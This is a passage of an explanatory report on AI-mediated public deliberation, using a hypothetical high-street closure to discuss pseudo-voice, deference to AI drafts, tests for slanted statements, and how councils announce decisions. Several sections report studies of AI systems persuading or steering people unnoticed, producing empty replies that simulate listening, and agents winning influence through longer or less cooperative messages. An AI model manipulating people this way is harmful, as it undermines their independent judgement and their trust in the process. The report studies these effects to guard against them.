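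Members of the majority could complain that the process was unfair because it rewarded people for objecting and broke the principle that everyone counts equally. If residents learned that criticism moves the text, they would also have a reason to exaggerate their objections. On the other hand, everyone had the same chance to criticise, and the majority kept most of the weight. Many of its members must also have liked the revisions. If 66 per cent of participants preferred the revised statement and the minority was 29 per cent, then at least 37 per cent of participants were majority members who preferred it, which is about half of the majority. This figure is rough because the preference results include groups that began in agreement.

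Nobody appears to have told majority members about the extra weight and asked whether they minded. Whether they would mind may depend on what the minority gains. Supporters of the closure lose little if the statement records that one supplier comes at ten, but lose something they care about if it recommends keeping the street open until eleven. The council could let any resident add a reason to the statement but require a vote to change a recommendation. It should announce this rule before the first draft, because if residents discover afterwards that the draft favours the minority, it will look like steering, even if the changes came from their own criticisms.

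### Comments that change nothing

In the late 1970s, the psychologist Robert Folger described a "frustration effect", in which people who have had a say and still get a result they consider unfair can end up more resentful than people who had no say. Researchers have found this less often than the usual benefit of voice. Folger's work suggests that it is more likely when people learn that others also consider the result unfair, as shopkeepers on the same street soon would.

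De Vries, Jehn and Terwel (2012) studied "pseudo voice", in which managers invite opinions they don't intend to consider. Employees who suspected this were less willing to speak up, and their teams had more conflict. If a council ignores comments on the draft, residents may therefore stop commenting, and the council could easily mistake their silence for agreement.

The students who gave some credit for being heard too late to affect the decision had no particular reason to feel cheated. But residents who spend an evening criticising a draft expect their criticism to count. They may rate the process well that night and badly a week later, if they see that the final text ignores what they said.

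Language models make pseudo-voice easy to produce. A system can send each of sixty residents a warm, specific reply within seconds and leave the draft unchanged. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) warns that organisations can win deference by displaying procedures that change little in practice. People may not notice at first that a right has little practical effect, since the job seekers in the hiring experiment valued a right of appeal although nobody had told them how often appeals succeeded.

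The council should therefore keep a public log of every challenge and what changed as a result, or why nothing did. The log should show success rates separately for supporters and opponents of the closure. A low rate does not prove pseudo-voice, since Lee and colleagues' groups seldom used a power that was real. But if residents make forty challenges and none succeeds, the council should explain why.

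The council can also test whether comments affect the AI's revisions. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* suggests regenerating a clause without a contribution to see what difference it made. A model's wording varies by chance, so an official could generate ten revisions with the comments about deliveries and ten without them. If the two sets treat deliveries alike, the comments had no detectable influence. If five comments make the same point, the official should remove all five, because removing only one would probably change nothing.

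### One clause from objection to dissent

Suppose clause 6 of the draft reads, "The high street should close to vehicles at 9 a.m. Shops can take their deliveries before then." But the shopkeeper's supplier doesn't come until 10 a.m.

1. **Objection.** Each clause has a number and a list of the interviews behind it. The shopkeeper challenges the second sentence of clause 6, on a short form or by telephone. An official enters the challenge in the log and must answer within two working days. Speed matters, because research that Wang and colleagues cite found that rejected borrowers cared more about the type and speed of a review than about who carried it out.

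2. **Correction.** The official finds that she told the interviewer about the ten o'clock delivery, but the AI summarised her as "flexible about delivery times". The official corrects the summary, she approves it, and the false sentence comes out of the draft. Residents don't vote on this step, because a majority has no authority over what she said or when her supplier arrives.

3. **New wording.** The system redrafts the clause from the corrected summary, and the shopkeeper writes a version of her own. Residents now have three options. Version A closes the street at nine without exceptions. Version B also closes it at nine but asks the council to provide a loading bay nearby. Version C, the shopkeeper's, closes it at eleven.

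4. **Vote.** All sixty residents rank the versions privately, without seeing any predictions of the result.

| Ranking | Residents |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 19 |
| B, A, C | 14 |
| B, C, A | 5 |
| C, B, A | 22 |

Version B beats A by 41 votes to 19 and C by 38 to 22, so it becomes clause 6. The log records that the shopkeeper's challenge corrected a factual error and resulted in the loading bay, but her proposal lost.

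5. **Dissent.** The shopkeeper still thinks the clause is wrong, because her stock arrives on pallets that she can't wheel round the corner. She writes up to 150 words explaining this, and any resident who agrees may sign. Neither the AI nor the council may edit her text. It appears directly beneath clause 6, with the signatures and the result of the vote, in every copy of the statement that goes to councillors or the public.

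## Checking that participants still judge for themselves

The residents who voted on clause 6 could correct, amend and reject the AI's text, but those powers protect them only if they use their own judgement. Suppose three residents who first opposed the closure support it after reading the draft statement. The retired driver has read about the cyclist's near misses and now thinks the cyclist is right. A florist has noticed that most of the others want the street closed and doesn't want to be the odd one out. A hairdresser assumes that a computer that has read all sixty interviews must have found the fairest answer.

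All three would count in a survey as having changed their minds, but only the driver did so because of another resident's reasons. The florist went along with what she thought was the majority, and the hairdresser deferred to a machine he thought was objective. Deferring can be reasonable, as when people rely on experts. But if twenty residents support the closure because the AI seemed to, the council is counting one machine's judgement twenty times, and it can't truthfully tell the shopkeeper that discussion persuaded them.

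### How far opinions moved

The most detailed evidence comes from the Habermas Machine experiments, in which participants privately rated their position on each question before and after the session. Tessler and colleagues scored each group's agreement as the percentage of members on one side minus the percentage on the other. A 3–2 split scores 20 (60 − 40), a 4–1 split scores 60 (80 − 20), and a unanimous group scores 100.

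Agreement rose by 5.9 to 9.3 points in the three main sets of experiments, averaging about 8. One person who switches from the minority to the majority turns a 3–2 split into 4–1 and adds 40 points, so an 8-point rise equals one such switch in every five groups, or one person in 25. This is a net figure, so more people may have changed their views in opposite directions or become more or less sure of the same view.

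In one set of experiments, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. If all the additional unanimous groups had started with a 4–1 split, they would account for about 6 points of that set's 8.6-point rise (0.158 × 40). Much of the convergence may therefore have come from lone dissenters joining the majority, and they are under the most pressure to conform.

Another 372 people, in 75 groups, rated one another's opinions instead of group statements, and their agreement did not change. Tessler and colleagues conclude that mediation brought people together and that merely seeing other views did not. But this result also makes it harder to attribute the convergence to other people's reasons, because these participants read the reasons in their original words and did not converge. A statement that organises five people's arguments may be more convincing than five separate paragraphs.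 However, it also suggests where the group stands, and participants knew an algorithm had written it, so conformity to the group or deference to the algorithm could produce the same result. The comparison groups also did not write criticisms, and writing them may have made people in the mediated groups think again.

In the experiment with human mediators, opinions converged to a similar degree in the rounds where the human's statement beat the AI's, which is evidence against the idea that participants deferred to the AI more than to a human. But this was an exploratory analysis of selected rounds, and everyone in them had also read the AI's statement.

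Among the 803 discussions that began with some disagreement, the majority grew in 29 to 32 per cent and the minority in 20 to 26 per cent, depending on the set of experiments. If everyone had been equally likely to switch sides, minorities would have grown more often than majorities, because majorities have more members to lose. Conformity would explain the shift towards majorities, but so would persuasion, since the larger side usually supplies more of the arguments.

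Participants' own accounts leave it unclear whether they still judged for themselves. They said they had moved closer to the group in 30.1 per cent of cases and had not changed their view in 60.3 per cent. But in 66.6 per cent of cases they chose the final group statement over their original opinion as the best expression of what they now thought. So in at least 26.9 per cent of cases, participants reported no change but preferred the group's text to their own. Some of them probably just thought it was better written, though others may have adopted its position without noticing.

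### Tests for slanted drafts

Tessler and colleagues also checked whether biased drafts had caused the changes. They used the language model's scores for how far each text agreed with the proposal to calculate the share of each group's drafts that fell on the majority's side of the group's median opinion. Groups that saw a larger share of these drafts did not move reliably further towards the majority (p = 0.37).

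The researchers ran a similar test on an online citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. Separate groups discussed the same nine questions, and on five of them there was some evidence that opinion shifted in the same direction across groups. For example, support for reducing the prison population rose from 60 to 75 per cent, and for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country from 39 to 51 per cent. Good arguments could explain these shifts, but so could a slant shared by all the drafts. Groups whose drafts leaned towards a proposal did not move reliably further towards it (p = 0.15).

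These tests make a large, crude bias less likely, but they could easily have missed a smaller one. The estimate in the second test was 0.11, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.03 to 0.25. If both measures ran from 0 to 1, a group whose drafts all favoured a proposal could have had up to 25 percentage points more members move towards it than a group with no such drafts. Measurement error also tends to hide relationships, and the model's scores for people's opinions correlated at only 0.64 with the people's own ratings.

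The researchers did not assign slanted and balanced drafts at random, either. Groups that get one-sided drafts have usually written one-sided opinions, so they differ from other groups in their opinions as well as their drafts. A draft can also score exactly in the middle while giving one side's best argument and the other side's worst. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge in their 2026 review that the measure is imperfect, because common ground often involves new ways of framing an issue that a blend of the original opinions would not contain.

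Even a perfect test for slant would not detect deference. If every draft were balanced and every participant adopted it because a computer had written it, the drafts would pass the test and agreement would rise, even though nobody had weighed anyone else's reasons.

### The appearance of objectivity

The political philosophers Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg raised this possibility in "AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes", a letter published in *Science* in May 2025. According to *Letter in Science (2025)*, a short summary by the philosophy research group MINT Lab, they argue that participants may have trusted the Habermas Machine because they misunderstood how much its results depend on its designers' choices. In *What if everybody argued at the same time?*, the journalist Matt Pearce quotes two of their examples. Different voting rules can produce very different collective choices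 from the same opinions, and changing the model's parameters would affect which statements it selects as most representative.

In the example of the three high street drafts, a different counting rule would have replaced the compromise with the draft that kept the cars. If a resident accepts the statement because she thinks the computer simply found the group's opinion, her acceptance depends on a mistake, because she doesn't know that someone chose the rule.

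Cohen and Kugelberg call for research on how such beliefs affect outcomes, and their argument does not depend on showing that participants held them. Tessler and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. They presented their review at a workshop in April 2025, a month before the letter. The version published in 2026 repeats the finding on bias but does not discuss perceived objectivity as a cause of agreement. It recommends overcoming distrust of algorithms by explaining how the system works and emphasising that it follows democratic principles such as fairness. Explaining the system would help with Cohen and Kugelberg's concern, but emphasising its fairness could make the problem worse.

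It is hard to predict whether residents would defer to a machine or discount what it wrote. The AI penalty suggests that many would discount it, and most of the experiments on algorithmic decisions found that people thought algorithms less fair than humans. But *For Me or Against Me?* reports four studies in which people who received an unfavourable decision thought it fairer, and were more willing to accept it, when AI rather than a human had made it. If this applies to public decisions, the losing side may be the most likely to accept a result because a machine produced it. A council that saw only that most losers had accepted the result would think it had earned their consent.

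People can also follow an AI that offers no argument. In an experiment from *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, saw an AI's answer and could then change their own. They changed it in about 33 per cent of cases when the AI disagreed and 0.3 per cent when it agreed. The AI was biased, but participants had been told only that it was trained for the task. Judging faces quickly is very different from deciding the future of a street, where people have reasons of their own and more time. Still, the experiment separates reliance on an AI from persuasion, because the AI gave participants only its answer.

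### Influence that people don't notice

AI can also change opinions by helping people write. AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023) describes an early experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues, who asked people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had an AI assistant whose suggestions favoured one side. The assistant affected what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

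*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers an explanation. People using an opinionated assistant stopped searching their memories for ideas and instead evaluated and developed the ones it suggested. Its review of earlier work notes that writers are often unaware of this influence. So the council needs more than residents' own answers to find out whether an AI influenced them. The Habermas Machine's participants almost never reported unwanted pressure, but they could report only the pressure they noticed.

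The largest recent experiments tested AI systems that researchers had instructed to persuade. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 UK adults discussed political issues with 19 language models. On a 100-point scale, conversation with GPT-4o shifted opinion 2.94 points, or 41 per cent, more than a 200-word text by the same model. This implies that the text alone shifted opinion by about 7 points (2.94 ÷ 0.41). A group statement is also a short text that people read once or twice, though its purpose is different.

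*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) then compared AI with people who persuade professionally or competitively. Elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing, moved opinion by 8.3 points, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than they did. Of the people who initially opposed the position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to humans, depending on the type of persuader.

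The AI's advantage came mainly from how much information it could supply. Its replies averaged 294 words, while the debaters' averaged 54. When the researchers restricted the AI to about 51 words a message and slowed it to human speed, it was no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching. This supports the limits on how much an AI facilitator may say, but even the restricted AI was as persuasive as a trained debater.

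The AI persuaded people with information, but in the 2025 experiments, the methods that made AI more persuasive also made its claims less accurate. A resident who changes her mind because of twenty claims she has no time to check is partly trusting their source. Her change of mind can therefore involve both persuasion by reasons and deference to the AI, and a test can only estimate how much each contributed.

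A mediator is not instructed to win an argument, so these figures show what AI-written text can do rather than what a mediator normally does. But an AI with neutral instructions can still influence people, as the shift in charity allocations showed.

### A procedure for the council

A rise in agreement does not by itself show that the AI caused it. *The emergence of moral alignment within human groups* reports that people's private ratings of moral dilemmas converged after they discussed the dilemmas with other people. The council therefore needs to know what would have happened without the AI and at which stage people changed their minds.

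The experiment by Li and colleagues on preparing with a chatbot shows why the stages matter. They measured opinions on a seven-point scale before preparation, after preparation and after the group discussion.

| Average change in opinion, in either direction | Prepared with the chatbot | Watched a video |
|---|---|---|
| During preparation | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| During group discussion | 0.55 | 0.70 |
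| From start to finish | 0.73 | 0.79 |

The totals are smaller than the sum of the stages because some people moved back. A researcher who stopped measuring after the preparation would have concluded that the chatbot was changing people's minds, while one who measured only at the start and finish would have seen no effect. Li and colleagues take the similar totals as evidence that the chatbot did not systematically steer people, but similar totals don't prove that people moved for the same reasons.

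The council could use the following procedure for the high street:

1. Before the interview, each resident completes a private ballot, marked with a number rather than a name. It asks how strongly they support closing the street at nine, from 0 to 100, what their reasons are and how many of the sixty they think agree with them. They write the reasons without AI help. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), based on five studies with 2,939 writers, examines how such help can give readers a false impression of a writer's views, and here it could also change the views themselves.

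2. Residents complete the same ballot after their discussion but before they see a draft. Any change up to this point comes from the interview, the discussion or the passage of time.

3. The council prepares two drafts that have both passed the check against the interviews. One recommends closing the street at nine and the other at eleven. Each resident reads one of them first, chosen at random, and completes a third ballot alone. This provides the random variation that the Habermas Machine's bias tests lacked.

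4. The council also varies when residents learn who wrote the draft. The AI writes some drafts and an official writes others, and the invitation says so. A random half of residents learn the author's identity before reading, and the rest learn it as soon as they have completed the ballot. Nobody receives a false label.

5. Some groups discuss the closure and complete the ballots at the same times, but read a selection of residents' own opinions instead of a draft. They show how far people would have moved anyway.

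6. Everyone then reads both drafts, learns who wrote them and discusses them before the binding vote. The experiment must not decide the closing time by giving more people one draft than the other.

7. A month later, residents complete the ballot again and explain their view without looking at the statement.

The fifth step follows a principle from Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, by the developers of DeliberationBench, a test of AI influence. The piece points out that an AI which never changed anyone's opinion would be a poor source of information, so the aim can't be to eliminate its influence. It argues that an AI's influence should resemble that of a deliberative poll, in which people discuss an issue with balanced information. By that standard, it would be a concern if opinions in the groups with an AI draft moved much further than in the other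 groups, or in a different direction. Similar movement would be reassuring about the result, but people in both kinds of group might still have been conforming.

### Which result would indicate deference

The clearest sign of deference would be that the same words have more influence when people know an AI wrote them. The figures below are invented and cover only residents who read an AI draft.

| Average support for closing at nine (0 to 100) | Learned afterwards that AI wrote the draft | Knew beforehand that AI wrote the draft |
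|---|---|---|
| Read the draft recommending nine | 56 | 60 |
| Read the draft recommending eleven | 52 | 48 |
| Difference due to the draft | 4 | 12 |

The choice of draft changed average support by 4 points among residents who did not know who wrote it and by 12 points among those who did. Both groups read the same arguments, so knowing that AI wrote the draft added 8 points to its influence. If naming the official added just as much to the influence of the official's drafts, residents would be deferring to whoever the council put in charge. If it added much less, they would be deferring to AI in particular. If naming the AI instead made its drafts less influential, residents would on average be discounting them rather than deferring, though a few might still defer.

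The 4-point difference may come from good arguments in each draft, but it also means whoever picks the draft can influence the result. When the drafts recommend different things, the council should show residents both before any vote.

Sixty residents are too few for this test. If the change between ballots has a standard deviation of 15 points and answers are independent, the test needs about 110 people in each of the table's four cells, or 440 people who read an AI draft, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the extra 8 points. Several councils would have to pool their results, as with the test of legitimacy.

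A single council can still look at the reasons residents gave. Someone persuaded by a neighbour can usually say what the neighbour's point was. For example, the retired driver's second ballot might mention the near misses, which his first did not. If the hairdresser moved 30 points after reading the draft and wrote only that "the analysis was fair", deference is more likely. An official who doesn't know which draft each person read should sort these answers. The answers are only clues, because some people explain good reasons badly and others can copy a reason from the draft.

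Conformity needs a separate check. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), participants were more likely to accept an argument after they saw an AI agent accept it during the conversation. People may react similarly when they learn that their neighbours have been persuaded. The council could show a random half of residents the true count from the second ballot before they complete the third. If those residents move towards the larger side and the others don't, the count is influencing them, and the council should keep such counts private until after the binding vote.

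Another test follows from Cohen and Kugelberg's argument. Where a different counting rule would have chosen a different draft, the council could tell a random half of residents so before the third ballot and the rest before the binding vote. That fact has no bearing on whether vans need the street at ten o'clock, so if support for the draft's recommendation drops sharply among the residents who were told, part of that support came from a belief that the machine had found the only fair answer.

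The one-month follow-up needs a fair comparison, because opinions formed by listening to arguments also fade. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's immediate effect on opinions remained after a month. Some fading among the residents would therefore be normal. If opinions faded much faster among those who had known beforehand that AI wrote the draft, or if those residents could no longer give a reason for the view they had adopted, that would suggest deference.

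The council should also record what residents do in that month, such as signing a petition to reopen the street. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that talking to a persuasive AI made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition. But the persuasion strategies that changed attitudes most were not the ones that changed behaviour most, so a resident's ballot answer is a weak guide to whether she will act on it.

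If these checks point to deference, the council does not have to discard the statement, which may still describe the residents' views accurately. But it should not present the ballots completed after the draft as evidence of what discussion achieved. The second ballot is better evidence because residents completed it after talking to one another but before reading anything the AI had drafted.

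## Presenting the decision to those who lost and those who were absent

The council votes to close the high street to vehicles from nine in the morning. The shopkeeper, who corrected the draft, voted for a later closing time and published her dissent, learns that she has lost. A baker two doors away, whom the council never invited, reads the news in the local paper. Anything either of them said about the process before learning the result is weak evidence of whether they consider the outcome legitimate, because both could still hope the decision would go their way.

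### An experiment in which everyone lost

Fulay and colleagues designed their experiment around the moment when people learn they have lost. They asked 181 people in the United States to vote on three proposals: raising the federal minimum wage to $30 an hour, using race and gender in hiring to combat inequality, and strongly favouring domestic over foreign job applicants. After each vote, participants saw a page with a simulated result, which always went against them, and a brief justification.

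About half the participants had done the 45-minute AI interview in an earlier phase of the study. About half used an interactive display after voting and before learning the result. The display charted each interviewee by how strongly a language model predicted they would support the proposal. Participants who used it had to open three profiles, one each with low, medium and high predicted support, and could listen to recordings of those people describing their lives. On average they opened four profiles and listened to six minutes of audio.

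The table shows, in standard deviations, how each group differed from people who had neither the interview nor the display. The figures are calculated from Fulay and colleagues' estimates.

| Measure | Interview only | Display only | Interview and display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the process | 0.19 | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| Understanding of the decision | 0.19 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| Feeling heard | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
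| Willingness to comply | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.22 |

Among people who had not done the interview, the display greatly increased trust and understanding (p < 0.001 for both). They also came to see other participants as more rational and more worthy of respect. Their support for the policies hardly changed, so the display apparently did not raise trust by persuading them. The interview made people feel more heard but had no reliable effect on the other three measures.

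The evidence on compliance is weaker. The display raised willingness to comply by 0.34 standard deviations (p = 0.06), but with about 45 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only effects of about half a standard deviation or larger. Agreement with a general statement about abiding by these decisions rose by 0.88 points on a seven-point scale. Agreement with "Even if I disagreed with certain proposal decisions, I would still adhere to them", the statement closest to losers' consent, rose by only 0.14 points, the smallest increase among the five questions. None of the five increases was statistically significant after correction for the number of questions.

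The comparison also probably overstates how much a display would add to an ordinary announcement. People who had neither the interview nor the display voted and then read that they had lost, and Fulay and colleagues accept that this may have been an artificially weak basis for connecting with others. A council would normally publish at least a report and the minutes.

The rise in reported understanding also does not mean that people knew more about how the decision came about. Participants agreed more strongly that they understood why each decision was made, even though no decisions had actually been made. A council could raise the same score by giving plausible reasons that played no part in its vote.

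### Why interviewees gained less trust

The display raised trust by 0.71 standard deviations among people who had not done the interview, but by only 0.18 among those who had. Fulay and colleagues suggest that interviewees felt more invested in the process and so reacted more negatively when it went against them. This resembles the frustration effect Folger described. One interviewee, who had not seen the display, said they would feel heard if a proposal went their way but not if it failed.

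The ratings only partly fit this explanation. If interviewees had felt ignored, they should have reported feeling less heard, but those who also saw the display felt the most heard of any group. They may have believed that the system listened to them and still distrusted the result.

Interviewees could also catch the system's mistakes, because the display included their own predicted positions. The model put people on the right side of a proposal about 82 per cent of the time. If its errors were independent, about 45 per cent of interviewees would have seen themselves placed on the wrong side at least once in three proposals (1 − 0.82³). People who had not been interviewed could not check the system this way.

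Recruitment could also account for some of the difference. Fulay and colleagues invited earlier interviewees back for the vote and recruited new people for the other groups. The interviewees had already given up an hour and agreed to let strangers hear their voices. Statistical controls for age, politics and similar characteristics may not remove this difference between the groups.

An experiment could separate these explanations by randomly assigning people to the interview and letting some of them win. If investment is the cause, interviewees who win should trust the process at least as much as other winners do. If spotting errors is the cause, trust should fall mainly among those whom the model misplaced, whether they win or lose. Until someone runs this experiment, the council should not assume that a long interview will make losing easier to accept, and it should expect its most involved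 residents to examine the announcement most closely.

### Profiles selected to match the result

Fulay and colleagues had to make the display consistent with the announced result. A supporter of the $30 minimum wage who saw a chart full of fellow supporters and then read that the proposal had failed would have had good reason to doubt the result. The researchers therefore chose the profiles to match the result each participant would see. Supporters saw profiles that leaned against the wage, with average predicted support of 41 out of 100, while opponents saw profiles that leaned in favor, with an average of 63. The recordings were genuine and came from the same pool of interviews.

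This was a sound experimental control because it put every participant on the losing side of a decision that matched the visible balance of opinion. It also means that trust rose among people who saw an unrepresentative selection of the interviewees. One participant suspected that the percentages were invented, then heard their own recording and concluded that the profiles were real. The profiles were real, but the participant could not judge from one recording whether the selection was representative.

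An organiser who wanted to make a decision look popular could do the same thing without faking any recordings. The council should therefore include every resident who consents, or draw a random sample and let someone outside the council repeat the draw. Since it has residents' actual ballots, it should use those rather than a model's predictions.

Fulay and colleagues gave people pseudonyms, but in a small town customers would recognise the shopkeeper's voice. When residents are asked for consent, they should be able to choose a written extract instead of audio, and to withdraw it later.

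### How people outside the room react

The baker is most like the participants who saw the display without having been interviewed. They could only vote on proposals shaped by other people's interviews. One of them felt at a greater disadvantage than those interviewed, because being able to speak "gave meat to their vote". Yet this group's trust rose most. That is a mildly encouraging sign that showing the rest of the town what the sixty residents said could raise trust, although the participants, unlike the baker, were paid to look at the display.

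Better evidence on outsiders comes from Ireland, where most voters already know what a citizens' assembly is. In *Scaling Up?*, Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022) asked 1,309 Irish adults whether the country should introduce a basic income of €200 a week, paid for by higher taxes and replacing most other welfare benefits. Everyone then read about an imaginary decision that went against their answer, made by either parliament or a referendum. In some versions, a mini-public had considered the question first and made a recommendation, which did not always match the final decision. The averages below are derived from the published estimates.

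| How the decision was made | Fairness (0 to 10) | Acceptance (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament, without a mini-public | 4.70 | 5.52 |
| Parliament overturned a mini-public | 5.01 | 5.58 |
| Parliament followed a mini-public | 5.94 | 6.32 |
| Referendum, without a mini-public | 6.30 | 6.79 |
| Referendum overturned a mini-public | 6.88 | 7.00 |
| Referendum followed a mini-public | 6.94 | 7.12 |

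Across both ways of deciding, a mini-public raised perceived fairness by 0.96 points and acceptance by 0.58 when the final decision followed its recommendation. When the decision went against the mini-public, fairness rose by only 0.45, and the 0.14 rise in acceptance could easily have been due to chance. A referendum had a larger effect than a mini-public in either case, adding about 1.5 points to fairness and 1.2 to acceptance.

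Because everyone lost, people in the "followed" versions learned that a group of ordinary citizens had also disagreed with them, while people in the "overturned" versions learned that the citizens had taken their side and lost too. The experiment therefore cannot fully separate respect for the mini-public from the effect of hearing whose side it was on. Persuasion is an unlikely explanation, since people were equally likely to change their minds about basic income in every version. The result suggests that the baker would find a closure a little easier to accept if sixty residents had recommended it than if the council had acted alone.

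It would be only a little easier. A gain of 0.58 on a ten-point scale is about a seventh of the gain from getting the preferred outcome in the Swedish experiment on begging, though the two studies differ in many ways. The gain also came from people with little trust in politicians. Among those with more trust, a mini-public made no difference to perceived fairness or acceptance of the decision, even when its recommendation prevailed.

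People also miss much of what they read. When Germann and colleagues checked afterwards, 22 per cent of respondents could not correctly say whether a mini-public had been involved, and 40 per cent could not recall the final decision. The main results held among those who remembered everything. Even so, a reader skimming the local paper will probably take in less than a survey respondent, so the council should use the first two sentences to state the decision and the residents' part in it.

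### When officials do not follow the recommendations

Most mini-publics only advise, and officials often depart from the advice. According to figures that Germann and colleagues cite, the French government rejected 53 per cent of the recommendations from its Citizens' Convention for Climate and weakened or otherwise changed another 37 per cent.

In Ireland, overturning a mini-public's recommendation removed most of the benefit of convening the mini-public, but did not leave people less accepting than if it had never met. It made no difference whether politicians or voters overturned the recommendation. But in a parallel experiment on transport policy in Belgium, people were less willing to accept a decision when the government had ignored a mini-public than when it had decided without one. This difference may be partly because Irish readers considered a yes-or-no question, while Belgian readers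 considered competing ways to spend a fixed budget. Germann and colleagues also warn that a backlash could develop if officials repeatedly ignored recommendations, which a single scenario cannot test.

These experiments varied whether officials followed the advice, not how well they explained a refusal, so they give no good basis for promising the council that an explanation will restore acceptance. Explaining a refusal is still worthwhile, because residents cannot challenge reasons they have not seen. Refusing less often is safer. Before the residents meet, the council can rule out options it could not afford or lawfully adopt, and commit to a public vote on every recommendation that remains.

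### Whether absent residents feel represented

People who did not take part in a citizens' assembly may accept its outcome more readily if they see its participants as "people like me". *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies* (Kalayci, Varsamis and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that supports this link and examines what kind of likeness matters. In two surveys, of 1,151 and 576 people in the United Kingdom, respondents repeatedly chose which of two imaginary assembly members would represent them better.

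Sharing a political party mattered most whenever the profiles included it. For an assembly on climate change, sharing a level of concern about the climate mattered more than any demographic characteristic, such as age, gender, education or region. Kalayci and colleagues also found that the usual demographic quotas do not balance opinions. Panels they drew from their respondents using these quotas reflected the respondents' climate concern no better than simple random samples did, and adding party quotas barely helped.

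So the baker learns little that she cares about from a statement that the sixty residents "reflected the town by age and gender". She would learn more from comparing the share of them who opposed the closure before the first meeting with the share in a survey of the whole town. If few of the sixty were opponents, the council should say so before the losing side works it out.

### Recommendations produced with AI help

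Very few experiments have tested how the wider public judges a mini-public's recommendations when AI helped produce them. None of the studies discussed so far told outsiders about such a recommendation, varied whether a person or an AI had mediated, and then asked those who lost whether they accepted the decision. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found an AI penalty among people imagining they might take part, and Lünich and colleagues studied the use of AI to assist politicians.

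*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) reports a related experiment in which 746 people in the United States helped divide budgets among priorities in AI safety. Each person tried three processes. In one, they joined a discussion with four AI characters. In another, an AI agent interviewed them and then spoke for them in the discussion. In the third, a single AI interviewed them and wrote the policy without discussion. Average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 when people spoke for themselves, 6.9 when an agent spoke for them and 6.1 when a single AI wrote the policy.

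Ratings of procedural justice followed a slightly different pattern. The two processes that included a discussion scored 0.30 and 0.25 standard deviations above the single AI, and did not differ reliably from each other. People apparently considered an exchange of arguments fairer than one system's synthesis, even when software produced most of the arguments. If that holds for outsiders, "residents debated the question and an AI helped to draft their statement" will sound fairer to the baker than "an AI analysed sixty interviews", though the council may use only the description that is true.

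Everyone in this experiment contributed to the policies they judged, so it provides no direct evidence about people who did not take part. No other humans joined the discussions, and the published comparisons do not separate people who got the budget they wanted from those who did not. Outsiders also have a reason for suspicion, because in almost 6,000 simulated discussions from the same research, agents had more influence on the budget when they were instructed to write longer messages or cooperate less. About 80 per cent of the human participants were moderately or extremely worried about this kind of manipulation. If absent residents send agents, people in the town will want to know who instructed those agents and how.

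The missing experiment would be fairly cheap. Researchers could adapt the Irish design, tell all respondents that the decision went against them, and vary whether a person or an AI drafted the mini-public's statement. Because respondents would answer individually, a non-inferiority test with the same margin as before would need only about 620 people. The survey would measure only reactions to a description of the process, but most of the town will only read or hear about the process anyway.

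It should also compare people with low and high trust in politicians. In Ireland, only those with low trust showed a benefit from a mini-public. If they are also the most wary of an AI that politicians chose, using AI could remove that benefit.

### What the announcement should contain

The people Fulay and colleagues interviewed after their experiment said that, to accept a defeat, they wanted to see the votes, read why a proposal had passed or failed, and have some way to question or revisit the result. The table applies this to the high street, with invented figures.

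| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Tally | "Councillors voted 15 to 8 to close the high street to vehicles from 9 a.m. Of the sixty residents who studied the question, 41 accepted a statement recommending this and 19 did not. Before they met, 29 supported a closure. After their discussions, but before they read any AI draft, 35 did." |
| Reasons | "Drivers and cyclists reported repeated near misses between nine and eleven. We considered closing at eleven, but that would have left the street open when most of them happen. Some shops will lose their ten o'clock delivery to the door." |
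| Objections | "Residents challenged the draft 31 times, and 23 challenges changed it. Opponents of the closure made 20 of the challenges, and 14 of theirs succeeded. We did not adopt clause 9, on free Saturday parking, because of its cost. A dissent appears under clause 6." |
| Role of the AI | "An AI system interviewed 52 residents, and staff interviewed eight. It drafted the statement and predicted residents' preferences to choose which drafts they saw. It did not chair meetings, count the final votes or make the decision." |
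| Appeal | "Until 30 June, you can report an error or object to how we reached this decision. Anne Holt at the town hall will reply within ten working days. We will review the closing time after six months." |

The tally includes three counts of residents' opinions because the last one alone wouldn't show when people changed their minds. It also lists support for a closure separately from acceptance of the statement, since some of the 41 may still dislike the result.

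A council should give reasons for its decision beyond majority support. One participant in Fulay and colleagues' study objected that an announcement citing only majority support left out whether the policy would be good for business. The council should report the reasons councillors gave when they voted, along with the strongest opposing argument and the decision's disadvantages for those who lost. An AI system could shorten the minutes, but the council should not ask it to write a justification afterwards.

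The council's account of the AI's role has to say that the AI shortlisted the drafts, a step that is easy to leave out because residents made the final choice. If the shopkeeper learns later that software decided which drafts she could vote on, she will wonder what else the council omitted. People who read the short version should be able to get the full log of challenges, the statement and the dissents with one click or one visit to the counter.

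The council should send the announcement to the sixty residents a day before publishing it. They are the most likely to notice a mistake in it, and a participant who learns from the newspaper that she lost has little reason to feel like a valued member of the town.

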